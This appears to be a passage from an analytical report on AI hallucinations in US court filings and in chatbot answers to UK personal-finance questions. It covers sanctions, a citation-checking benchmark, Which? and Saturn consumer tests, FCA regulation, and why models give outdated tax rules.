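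Deterrence is hard to measure with these records. Liu and colleagues quote judges who had concluded that lighter sanctions did not work. The number of lawyer entries rose from 207 to 361 as penalties became harsher, but far more lawyers may have been using AI by then. The fall in the quarterly totals during 2026 could reflect either harsher penalties or better models, since models improved over the same months. Separating the two causes would require comparing strict and lenient courts over the same period.

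Time pressure limits what punishment can achieve, because lawyers who file hallucinated citations often say they had no time to check them. Courts also have fewer ways to punish people who represent themselves, because these litigants have no law licence to suspend. Courts can still dismiss their claims or order them to pay costs. A Maine court did both in June 2023, eight days before the *Mata* ruling, in a case that Charlotin lists.

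Sanctions may also change what the errors look like. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit observed that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*). In Delaware, a lawyer removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false claims in the brief, and the Court of Chancery ruled on sanctions on November 13, 2026 (Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). Removing the quotation marks makes a brief harder to check, because searching for the exact words no longer exposes the error.

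### Testing an automatic checker

Liu and colleagues tested whether models could do this checking. They planted errors in half of 1,000 short excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and added the 300 answers about holdings from *Large Legal Fictions* that they had checked against Westlaw. The 1,300 excerpts contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are faulty.

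| Error | How the researchers planted it | Share found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | Changed the volume, reporter or page to an implausible value | over 80% |
| Mismatched name | Swapped in the name or citation of another real case | over 80% |
| Wrong pinpoint page | Changed the page, for instance from 514 to 511 | 52.8% |
| False quotation | Replaced one or two words with near-synonyms | 95.2% |
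| Misstated holding | Altered the claim so that the case no longer supported it | 83.2% |

GPT-5 worked as an agent. It listed every citation, quotation and legal claim in an excerpt and marked each as correct, hallucinated or pending. It could then search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, and read what it found. It updated the list after each step, and took about 15 steps per excerpt on average, with a limit of 30.

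On 390 excerpts set aside for testing, the agent found 84.4% of the errors. Without tools, GPT-5 found 58.2%.

The share of errors found is called recall. A program that flagged every line would have a recall of 100%, so testers also measure precision, the share of flags that are correct. GPT-5's precision was only 40.8%. The F1 score combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

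For GPT-5 this gives 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 / (0.408 + 0.844), or 55.0%. F1 is lower than the ordinary average of about 63% because it falls when one of the two measures is much worse than the other.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Opus 4.8, had the highest F1 score, 68.8%. It flagged errors more cautiously than GPT-5. 76.1% of the errors it flagged were real (precision), and it found 62.8% of all the errors in the filings (recall).

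| For every 100 errors | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 84 | 63 |
| Errors missed | 16 | 37 |
| False alarms | about 122 | about 20 |

*Calculated from the precision and recall that Liu and colleagues report.*

A law clerk with a good database might prefer GPT-5, because it catches 21 more errors than Claude Code and dismissing a false alarm can take only a minute. A court that sent a warning letter for every flag would do better with Claude Code, which raises fewer false alarms.

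False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in the test, where about one citation in four was faulty. GPT-5 wrongly flagged roughly 40% of genuine citations, and Claude Code about 6%. At those rates, a careful lawyer's brief with 50 genuine citations would get about 20 false flags from GPT-5 and 3 from Claude Code.

The length of full briefs is another difficulty. The excerpts had a median of two citations, yet GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of them, often after repeating searches that had already failed. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations. Checking it at GPT-5's pace would take thousands of steps.

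The planted errors may also differ from real ones. Swapping a word for a synonym leaves a sentence almost right, whereas the quotations that judges complain about are often entirely invented. However, the agents also found more than ten citation errors that nobody had planted. The people who wrote the briefs had made these errors years before ChatGPT, and the courts had received them uncorrected.

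### Law behind a paywall

GPT-5 did worst on pinpoint pages because the page numbers were not always available. American court opinions are in the public domain, but the page numbers that lawyers cite often come from commercial editions, and for many cases only Westlaw and LexisNexis have them. Of the opinions that the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no page numbers or no usable text, so even a better model could not have found the pinpoint pages in them.

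Gaps in the free databases also cause false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup did not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, apparently because it treated a missing record as proof that the case didn't exist. GPT-5 searched other sources more often and flagged 25.0%.

People face the same obstacle, because many decisions never appear in a printed reporter and lawyers cite them by a number in a private database, such as 2022 WL 4637582 on Westlaw. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* points out that a reader without a subscription may be unable to tell whether such a case is real. One sanctioned lawyer, who could use Westlaw only at a nearby law library during its opening hours, raised this in his defence. According to Practice Source, he had a point about the databases but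 no excuse for the brief, since lawyers should leave out any case they cannot verify.

US federal courts charge by the page for documents in their electronic system, and commercial services can cost as much as $100 for one search. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage since 2001, so an Ontario tribunal could tell a litigant that checking a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues want the United States to make its case law equally accessible, and they argue that heavier sanctions without such access might drive people without lawyers away from AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free checking tools already available from the Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener. But CourtListener does not show whether a later court has overruled a decision, so a case that passes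 the check may no longer be good law.

### Duties to verify

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already allows courts to sanction lawyers for signing filings with baseless legal claims, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Since 2023, some courts have added duties specific to AI.

Judge Brantley Starr of Texas was among the first to regulate AI use in filings, with a 2023 order requiring them to be free of AI or checked by a person against printed reporters or a traditional legal database (Washington Examiner's *Lawyers embrace AI tools amid lack of uniform rules in courts*). The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate from all lawyers but decided against it, while the Ninth Circuit required the firm it sanctioned in *Lnu* to provide one for two years. In Ohio, some courts require lawyers to disclose AI use and others ban generative AI from filings (Benesch's *Ohio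 Board of Professional Conduct Issues Ohio Ethics Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Florida requires court filings to include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. Unlike a disclosure rule, this requirement applies even when a lawyer doesn't know that a search engine's summary came from AI, and it covers false citations typed by hand. Sobel and his co-authors likewise argue that courts should not treat an error differently because a machine produced it.

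Their 6% figure also suggests a problem with Florida's wording. If ordinary lawyers get about that share of citations wrong, a brief with 50 citations will contain three defective ones on average, and many certificates signed in good faith will be false. Judges will have to decide whether a wrong page number breaks the rule or only an invented case does.

Pfefferkorn doubts that any certificate will be enough. Dozens of cases had reached Charlotin's database since July 2024, when the American Bar Association issued its formal opinion on generative AI. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they know AI is unreliable and then file its mistakes anyway. Still, a certificate would make it harder for them to claim they didn't know.

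### Suing the company behind the chatbot

All these rules put responsibility on the person who files, but an insurer is now trying to pass the cost to the company that made the chatbot.

On March 4, 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) and Kalish describe the allegations. A woman had settled a disability claim with Nippon in January 2024 and signed a release. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her the release ruled that out. She then turned to ChatGPT. Nippon claims that ChatGPT induced her to bring a frivolous lawsuit that was expensive to defend against, and that OpenAI was practising law without a licence.

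OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that she had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own case was the one to decide whether her arguments were appropriate. It also points out that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice (The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*). That agreement is a weaker defense against Nippon than it would be against the woman, because Nippon is suing over its own losses, not as a user of ChatGPT.

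The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, and the outcome may depend on which statute Nippon relied on. A 1917 Illinois statute bans corporations from providing legal services, and Kalish considers it the obvious fit for a company accused of giving legal advice through a chatbot. Nippon instead relied on an older statute written for unlicensed individuals, so OpenAI could win without the court deciding whether a chatbot's maker is responsible for bad legal advice.

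## Tests of chatbots on everyday money questions, 2025–2026

Most of the evidence about chatbots' errors on everyday money questions comes from tests in which people write questions and mark the replies. Opposing lawyers and judges can catch a fabricated case in a court filing, but when a saver asks a chatbot about a pension, usually nobody else sees the answer. The British consumer organisation Which? has run two such tests, and Saturn, a company that sells AI software to financial advisers, has run a much larger third test.

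### The £25,000 ISA allowance

In September 2025, Which? put 40 common questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above its search results. The questions covered money, law, health, consumer rights and travel. Experts at Which?, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included warning people to get professional advice. Google showed an AI Overview for only 28 of the questions, so the experts marked 228 answers.

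Which? published the chatbots' scores in November 2025. Perplexity came first with 71%, ChatGPT got 64% and Meta AI came last with 55%. Powell, who writes about investing, quotes the 64% as ChatGPT's accuracy on financial questions. But the score combines five criteria and four subjects, so ChatGPT could have lost marks for an unclear answer about diet, for example.

The researchers planted a mistake or garbled wording in one question on each subject. The one about money was "How should I invest my £25k annual Isa allowance?" An ISA is a British account that shelters savings or investments from tax, and a person can pay in at most £20,000 a year. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and advised on investing £25,000. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000.

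A saver who followed the uncorrected advice could put £20,000 with one provider and £5,000 with another. A single provider would probably refuse any payment above £20,000, but neither of the two would know about the other's account. The extra £5,000 would break the rules of HMRC, the UK tax authority, and would not qualify for the tax exemption. If it earned 4% in a year, or £200, a saver who owed 20% tax on that interest would pay £40. The saver would also have to sort out the accounts with HMRC. The harm would be minor, though the tax would be higher if the money were in shares and they had a good year.

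The ISA limit has been £20,000 since April 2017, so an old training cutoff can't explain the error. ChatGPT and Copilot more likely accepted the wrong figure because it was in the question, much as GPT-4 described dissents that judges had never written. OpenAI replied to Which? by recommending ChatGPT's search tool, but Laughlin notes that search is often off by default in chatbots. ChatGPT may therefore have answered the ISA question without searching the web.

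When asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity described HMRC's free service but also linked to refund companies that, according to Which?, are notorious for high fees and spurious charges. A check for false statements would miss this problem, because every sentence in such an answer could be true.

### Fifteen questions to five free tools

Which? ran a second test in 2026, this time only on money. It put 15 questions that people often search for, on subjects such as pensions, debt, tax and mortgages, to the free versions of five tools. Its specialists marked each answer out of 20 on each of five criteria: accuracy, honesty, relevance and usefulness, clarity, and ethical responsibility.

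| Tool | 2025 overall (40 questions, four subjects) | 2026 overall (15 money questions) | 2026 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested | not tested |

*Scores from the two Which? tests.*

An accuracy score of 58% is an average mark, so it does not mean that 42% of the answers were wrong. A tool could score 60% by getting 12 out of 20 for every answer, or by getting full marks for nine answers and none for the other six. People who act on the answers would be much worse off in the second case if they could not tell which six were worthless.

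Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, which is a fair criticism when ranking the tools. The 15 questions carry 300 marks for accuracy, and Gemini beat ChatGPT by about 27, a gap that two bad answers could produce. Perplexity fell from first place in 2025 to joint last in 2026, but the questions and the marking also changed, so the fall doesn't show that Perplexity got worse.

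The sample was small, but it contained real errors. When Which? asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that did not exist, Copilot quoted inaccurate rates, and the other three tools could not identify the best rates. Some other answers used outdated tax rates or American rules. A saver can fairly easily catch an invented account, because they will be unable to open it, but they might not notice a wrong rate on a real account until the interest is paid.

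The tools did best on questions that many web pages answer the same way, such as how much the state pension is worth. All five explained equity release, which lets older homeowners take money out of their homes without moving, fairly accurately. They also handled some missing information well. When the researchers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, every tool asked for their salary, and ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity also asked about the deposit.

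OpenAI objected that ChatGPT gave different results in the company's own testing with search switched on. Its statement did not say whether those results were correct, and users of the free version may not know to switch search on. But chatbot answers do vary from one attempt to the next. Josh Wilson, the Which? journalist who ran the test, accepted in an interview with Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?* that it was only a snapshot. He argued that the potential for harm would still be enormous if even one user in ten or twenty received such answers. This is reasonable, but a test that records one answer to each question cannot show whether an error reaches one user in twenty or half of them.

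### Saturn's 121 questions

According to the summary of Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026), a team of specialists put 121 questions to 18 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Saturn asked each model every question five times, which produced 10,890 answers. The headline figures leave out one model that its developer had retired.

*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) gives the fullest account of the results. The 17 remaining models passed 43% of the time on average. Their pass rate was 54% on the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation, and 12% on hard questions, which had several parts and combined tax rules with precise figures.

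| Models | Failed, all questions | Failed, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models | 57% | 88% |
| Free models | 63% | 93% |
| Paid models | 49% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 (reasoning), the best | 39% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst | 82% | 99% |

*From Randall and from Saturn's press text in Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*.*

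The overall failure rate of 57% depends partly on which models Saturn chose. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%, so an average of 57% implies that about ten of the 17 were free. A larger share of paid models would have lowered the overall rate. Failure rates also differed more among the free models than between the free and paid averages. The best free model, a version of ChatGPT 5.6 Luna, failed 56% of the time, 26 percentage points below Claude Haiku 4.5's rate.

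Saturn passed an answer only if it met every item on a list, and the lists covered figures, rules, warnings and deadlines. A model that met each of eight independent items 90% of the time would score 43%, the same as Saturn's average, so that average does not mean that most statements in the answers were false.

Randall reports four types of failure as shares of all failures. Multiplying each share by 57%, the overall failure rate, gives that type's share of all answers.

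| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in a way that no other category covers | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| Required figure, limit or deadline left out | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Fabricated rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Out-of-date rule | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| All other failures | 36.1% | 20.6% |

*The last row and the right-hand column are calculated.*

Omissions therefore make up at least 55.5% of the failures, or nearly a third of all answers. The press text also lists calculation errors, missing risk warnings and answers that did not reflect tax changes. These probably account for much of the last row, so the true share of omissions is likely higher.

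The calculation assumes that Saturn gave each failed answer a single label. The definition of the largest category suggests that it did, and the four published shares add up to only 63.9%, so the categories could be mutually exclusive. With single labels, an answer that both missed a deadline and invented a rule would be counted in only one category, so fabricated rules could occur in more than 3.5% of answers.

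If the 3.5% of fabrications were spread evenly, a person who asked ten such questions would have about a 30% chance of receiving at least one invented rule. In one example, Claude told a graduate moving abroad that student loan repayments could stop. No such exemption exists, and a graduate who relied on it could end up with higher monthly repayments.

Omissions can be as costly as errors. Some models advised people in debt to pay off the debts with the highest interest first. This makes sense for someone with several credit cards and a steady income, but someone who is also behind on rent and council tax could face eviction or a visit from bailiffs if they put those bills last because of their lower interest rates. The most expensive error Saturn reported was a mistake about pension tax that Claude Haiku 4.5 made in a test. Acting on it could have led to a £17,500 charge from HMRC.

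### Saturn's interest in the result

Saturn had a commercial reason to want chatbots to score poorly. Its customers are more than 750 firms that employ human advisers, and Saturn's *The State of AI in Advice* says the company was founded to expand access to "high-quality, human led advice". Evidence that chatbots are unreliable makes those advisers more attractive. Saturn's chief executive, Amal Jolly, also called in the report for the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), to regulate AI. Regulation would add costs for the companies whose chatbots compete with Saturn's customers.

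This interest could have influenced which questions Saturn asked, what it put on the lists and how it described the failures. In its press text, Saturn calls all of the failed answers "wrong", although many were only incomplete. The comparisons between models are more trustworthy, because Saturn gave each model the same questions and applied the same standard. Anyone can also check the false rules against official guidance.

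Chen (2026), in *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time*, acknowledges Saturn's commercial stake but writes that more than a dozen other outlets corroborated the findings. News reports that repeat a company's figures do not corroborate them; someone else would have to get similar results using the same questions or new ones.

The Which? tests provide some support, since Which? sells no financial software and found the same kinds of error. But Which? gave partial marks, so its scores cannot confirm the 57%. Another study shows how much scores depend on the marking method. Raconteur reports that PsyFi Money, a financial comparison site, gave ChatGPT 82 out of 100 for clarity, relevance and accuracy, but found worrying errors in every model.

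### Human advisers and no advice

None of the three tests measured how well people would have done on the same questions. Which? described its second test as comparing its journalists with chatbots, but the journalists marked the answers rather than writing their own. Saturn did not report how often a qualified adviser would meet its all-pass standard. Lawyers scored below the AI products in the Vals AI test, so human advisers might not get close to 100%.

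Such a test would miss some of an adviser's advantages. Advisers can read a client's pension statements, notice something the client did not think to mention, and call back the next day with a correction. But they can also pass on a chatbot's mistakes. Randall cites a warning from Macabacus, which makes software for finance firms, that most of these firms have sent a client an AI-generated error.

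Most people, though, would not realistically see an adviser instead. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Financial Times, says that about 9% of British adults take regulated financial advice. The others might search the web, ask a relative or do nothing. A chatbot answer that leaves out one deadline would fail Saturn's test but might still be better than any of these.

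Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, describes research at MIT's business school on this kind of advice. The AI advice encouraged people to save more, spread their investments and take less risk as they got older, all standard recommendations. It was worse at adjusting to shocks such as losing a job, and it let investments drift away from the intended mix. Someone with no savings plan could gain a lot from such advice in an ordinary year but receive poor advice after a redundancy.

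A test of isolated answers can find errors, but it can't show whether people act on them, check them first or would have made a worse decision alone. To learn how chatbot advice affects people's finances, researchers would have to assign people at random to a chatbot, an adviser or neither, and compare their finances a year or two later.

### How many people rely on chatbots for money

Estimates of how many people use AI for financial advice depend on the survey question. Lloyds Bank estimated that more than 28 million British adults, about half of the total, had used AI tools for financial guidance in the previous year, according to Raconteur. In the September 2025 Which? survey of 4,189 adults, only 17% said they relied on AI for financial advice. Both figures could be right, because someone who asked ChatGPT one question about mortgages would count as a user in the Lloyds estimate but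 probably wouldn't say they relied on it.

Use seems common in other countries too. Fortune (2026) quotes Vlad Golyk, who co-wrote a McKinsey report on wealth management, as saying that more than a third of consumers turn to tools such as Claude and ChatGPT for guidance on investments. They often do so before meeting their human adviser, who then has a chance to catch mistakes. Randall cites an April 2026 survey by the accounting firm EY, in which 49% of respondents had used AI in the previous six months to help with saving or investing.

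New investors may be the heaviest users. In July 2026, the FCA surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. About 80% of the less experienced ones had used AI for help with investing, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). New investors are also the least likely to notice a wrong allowance or a missing warning.

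There is much less evidence about losses. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Pearl.com, which commissioned or ran the survey, is a platform for professional services, so it too benefits when people distrust chatbots. The figure also relies on respondents' own explanations of their losses. An investor whose shares fell by $150 may blame the chatbot that suggested them, even if the suggestion was reasonable and the whole market fell. The survey result doesn't show how many people gained from the advice, or how many lost $100 on a tip from a friend.

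Other evidence is anecdotal. Powell writes that accountants have seen clients lose money on AI advice. According to 金融界, Sarah Coles of the investment company AJ Bell said some advisers had heard from clients who had received odd suggestions from AI and wanted to know whether they had done any damage. These accounts make it likely that some people have lost money, but nobody has reliably measured how many or how much.

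### What protection users have

A British customer who loses money because of bad advice from an authorised adviser can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay compensation, but someone who gets the same advice from ChatGPT cannot. If an adviser had made the pension mistake in Saturn's test, the client could have tried to recover the £17,500. A chatbot user would have had to pay the charge or sue the chatbot's maker, with an uncertain outcome.

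The difference arises because the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots to be outside its remit, while a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it, according to EconoTimes. The same answer about a pension could therefore come with protection in one app but not in another. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, has acknowledged that the boundary between regulated and unregulated advice is blurring, as Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reports.

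Many users do not know whether the financial information they get from AI is regulated. In the July survey, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that it was. In an earlier survey for the FCA, in April 2026, only 40% of the 5,026 respondents correctly said that a person who takes investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool would have no formal way to seek redress.

The FCA commissioned the April survey for the Mills Review, a study of how AI could change financial services for consumers by 2030. Its director, Sheldon Mills, published the review on July 6, 2026. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) lists seven recommendations. The first is to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter", the line between what the FCA regulates and what it does not. In its summary, *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expected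 the FCA to review that line within three to six months.

Another recommendation is a public-interest service that would use AI to help people understand their finances. The FCA already had some experience to build on. *Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) drew lessons from two pilots that used language models for consumer guidance. Testing a public service before release and updating it when tax limits change would address some of the errors Which? found.

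So far, the FCA has chosen not to seek wider powers. In his October 19, 2026 speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, Rusu (2026) asked AI companies to add "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to financial information, but set no deadline. Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, confirmed that the regulator would not push for a change in the law (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026).

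Disclaimers could correct the belief that somebody will pay compensation. They are less likely to help a user spot an invented student loan rule, because the same general warning appears with both right and wrong answers. Most chatbots already warn that they make mistakes, and in 2023 Willison doubted that ChatGPT's users paid attention to such warnings.

Banks and advice firms have clearer duties when they use AI themselves. The FCA relies on its existing Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for their customers, and Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) adds examples of good and poor practice but no new requirements. A firm remains responsible for bad answers even when another company supplies the AI.

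Software that acts on its own advice presents a further difficulty. In the April survey, 20% of respondents said they would be likely to use AI that could act autonomously within goals they had set, which the FCA equates to 11 million adults. A saver who reads about a £25,000 allowance in a chatbot's answer can check the figure before moving any money, but an agent might make the payment before the saver has checked. On November 24, 2026, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out what the regulator expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer such products.

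In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms. According to Chen, its December 2025 oversight report treats generative AI as a technology that firms must supervise, with approval before each new use and human review of what customers see. Chen presents these as new obligations, but FINRA's annual reports normally explain how existing rules apply rather than create new ones. Either way, FINRA's authority covers chatbots that brokers offer to their customers, but not a saver who asks ChatGPT directly where to put a pension.

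## Laws, rates and precedents that changed after training, 2024–2026

On October 30, 2024, the UK raised its main rates of capital gains tax, which people pay on profits from selling assets such as shares. The rates had been 10% and 20% since April 2016 and became 18% and 24% for sales from October 30, 2024, according to HMRC's *Changes to the rates of Capital Gains Tax*. When Which? asked chatbots in 2026 how to calculate the tax, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews still gave old rates.

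| Taxpayer | Tax at the old rate | Tax at the new rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rate | 20%, or £2,000 | 24%, or £2,400 | £400 |
| Basic rate | 10%, or £1,000 | 18%, or £1,800 | £800 |

*Tax on a £10,000 taxable gain on shares, after any tax-free allowance. The second row assumes that the gain does not push the person into the higher band.*

The old rates still apply to older sales. A higher-rate taxpayer who sold shares on October 29, 2024 owes 20%, and one who sold a day later owes 24%, although both sales fall in the same tax year. A chatbot therefore needs the date of the sale to give the right rate. HMRC's tax return for that year did not calculate the tax correctly for sales after the change, so people had to use a separate calculator and enter an adjustment (HMRC manual page *CG10245*). The October 2026 Budget left the headline rates unchanged despite rumours of a rise (Professional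 Adviser, *Budget 26*, 2026), so 24% is still the current rate.

Outdated rules accounted for only 2.3% of the failures in Saturn's test of money questions, but they are hard to catch because old pages state the same rules.

### Why knowledge can stop before the cutoff

Developers usually state one training cutoff for everything a model knows. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone et al., 2024) showed that this can be misleading. It defines a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as the tax code, as the date of the version that best matches the model's knowledge. In the paper's example, a model with a stated cutoff in 2023 knows the tax code only as it stood in 2022.

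To measure effective cutoffs, the researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and tested how well several open models predicted the words of each version. A model trained mostly on the 2019 versions should predict those best.

The training data of one model, RedPajama, included a complete copy of Wikipedia from 2023, yet the model best matched the articles as they stood in mid-2019. When Cheng and colleagues searched its training data for Wikipedia text, over 80% of what they found came from versions older than 2023. They identified two causes:

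- A web crawl made in 2023 collects whatever is online, including copies of articles that date back to 2016.
- Developers run software to delete duplicates, but it missed many near-copies, some of which differed only in their spacing.

The developers of another model, FalconRW, removed every page on Wikipedia's own site from the training data, but the model still matched Wikipedia as of about January 2020 because other websites had copied the articles.

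Old tax rates probably persist online in the same way. The 20% rate had more than eight years to spread through guides, blogs and forum posts, and many of those pages will still be online for the next crawl. The training data for a model trained in 2026 may include the correct rate many times but the old one far more often.

For *New York Times* stories, by contrast, the models' knowledge ended at about the same time as their training data. A newspaper publishes a story once, whereas encyclopedia articles, statutes and tax guides are revised repeatedly. A model might therefore have learned from the news that a rate went up and still repeat the figure from an old guide. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) reports a similar result. Models were 6% to 31% less accurate on facts that had changed, and they often gave the outdated answer to an open question even though they picked the current one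 from a list.

Developers can shift a model's effective cutoff by repeating sources in the training data. The Pile, an older training dataset, includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it matched that month closely. A model trained on the same data with duplicates removed matched an earlier date. Developers could likewise repeat the current tax rules, though someone would have to decide which sources to repeat.

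The models in *Dated Data* are old and small, and matching a text is not the same as answering a question. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested newer models with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and looked for dates when the average score suddenly dropped.

Grok 4's knowledge stayed strong until November 2024, the cutoff its developer stated. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, averaged 0.72 up to September 2023 and 0.19 afterward, although the researchers give its official cutoff as July 2024. Claude Sonnet 4, with a stated cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 until February 2023, then 0.93 until December 2024, and almost zero after that.

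Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop in Claude's scores reflects separate stages of training, but there are reasons to doubt this. Claude declined 47% of the questions in the middle period, so its scores may understate its knowledge. Scores for models from Google, Mistral and Moonshot also dropped in the second half of February 2023, so the questions may have become harder then. GPT-OSS-120B's gap is better evidence of an early effective cutoff, because the model declined few questions before its scores fell.

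A model's answer about its own training cutoff can be wrong. Grok 4 gave a date a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021.

### Stale answers from tools that search

Copilot and AI Overviews gave the old capital gains rates even though both draw on web pages. Microsoft told Which? that Copilot combines information from several web sources.

A search can fail to help in three ways. The first is that the model never runs one. A question about today's best savings rate obviously needs current information, but many questions depend on the date without mentioning it. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, without search, whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. Its answer relied on outdated American standards and left out that the level had become the EU's limit in February 2024. A model with a search tool could make the same mistake if nothing in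 the question triggered a search.

Second, the search can find an old page. For *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, Jenkin (2026) asked the free version of ChatGPT about savings accounts on March 10, 2026, and compared its answers with figures from the data company Moneyfacts. ChatGPT recommended a Marcus account and gave its rate as 4.5%, when it was paying 3.75%. A saver with the £25,000 Jenkin asked about would earn £187.50 a year less than expected. Jenkin blames outdated websites. Jenkin also got different figures and sources when repeating the question on other days.

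The third is that the model finds the right page and answers from memory anyway, as the Thomson Reuters tool apparently did with the *Casey* test.

ChatGPT told Jenkin that the UK's compensation scheme protects savings up to £85,000 if a bank fails. The limit had risen to £120,000 three months earlier, on December 1, 2025. When Jenkin asked directly how much was protected, ChatGPT repeated the old figure. It gave the new limit and linked to the scheme's website only when Jenkin asked for its source, perhaps because the request triggered a search. The error was fairly harmless, since a saver who believed it would split money between banks sooner than necessary.

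Models sometimes give outdated answers even about changes made before their training cutoff. In the Which? test, ChatGPT directed someone looking for a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which MoneyHelper had replaced in 2021.

### A limit that changed back before it took effect

Governments often announce a rule long before it starts, and sometimes drop it. At the November 2025 Budget, the UK government announced that the annual cash ISA limit for people under 65 would fall from £20,000 to £12,000 from April 2027. In its *Tax free savings newsletter 19 November 2025* (2025), HMRC told account providers to expect the change. The government's *ISA reform 2027 anti circumvention rules factsheet* (2026), published on June 23, listed the £12,000 limit under "Key facts" with a start date of April 6, 2027.

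On October 28, 2026, a new chancellor, John Healey, scrapped the cash ISA cut for under-65s, Investment Week's *Budget 26* (2026) reports. HMRC has since confirmed that the cut will not go ahead, according to Financial News' *HMRC drops under-65 cash Isa cut* (2026).

Suppose a 40-year-old asks how much they can pay into a cash ISA in May 2027.

| When they ask | Best answer at the time |
|---|---|
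| Before the November 2025 Budget | £20,000 |
| From that Budget to October 27, 2026 | £12,000 |
| Since October 28, 2026 | £20,000 |

A model trained in early 2025 would get the ISA limit right by luck. Claude Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, so it probably includes months of pages announcing the £12,000 limit and none about its cancellation. A later cutoff can therefore make an answer worse. In its 2026 test, Which? praised Copilot's answer about ISAs for pointing out the upcoming cut, but that answer would now mislead savers because the cut has been cancelled.

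Other changes have not yet taken effect. BDO's *How will the 2026 Budget affect your plans?* (2026) describes a cut to Business Asset Disposal Relief, which gives people who sell a business a capital gains rate of 18%. The lifetime limit on gains that qualify falls from £1 million to £500,000 for sales from April 6, 2027. An owner who makes a qualifying gain of £900,000 in March 2027 would owe £162,000. If the sale took place a month later, £400,000 of the gain would be taxed at 24% instead, and the bill would be £186,000. An owner who relied on an answer that gave the current limit without its end date could therefore pay £24,000 more.

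Even announced tax plans can go out of date before they take effect. *Chancellor announces cash Isa U-turn, but hikes savings tax further* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the tax on savings interest will rise in April 2027 by more than the government first proposed. Pages that describe the original increase are therefore already wrong.

### When a precedent stops being good law

Before lawyers cite a court decision, they have to check that it is still "good law", meaning that they can still rely on it. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, explains that a court may overrule a decision because the decision got the law wrong or because the court wants to change the law.

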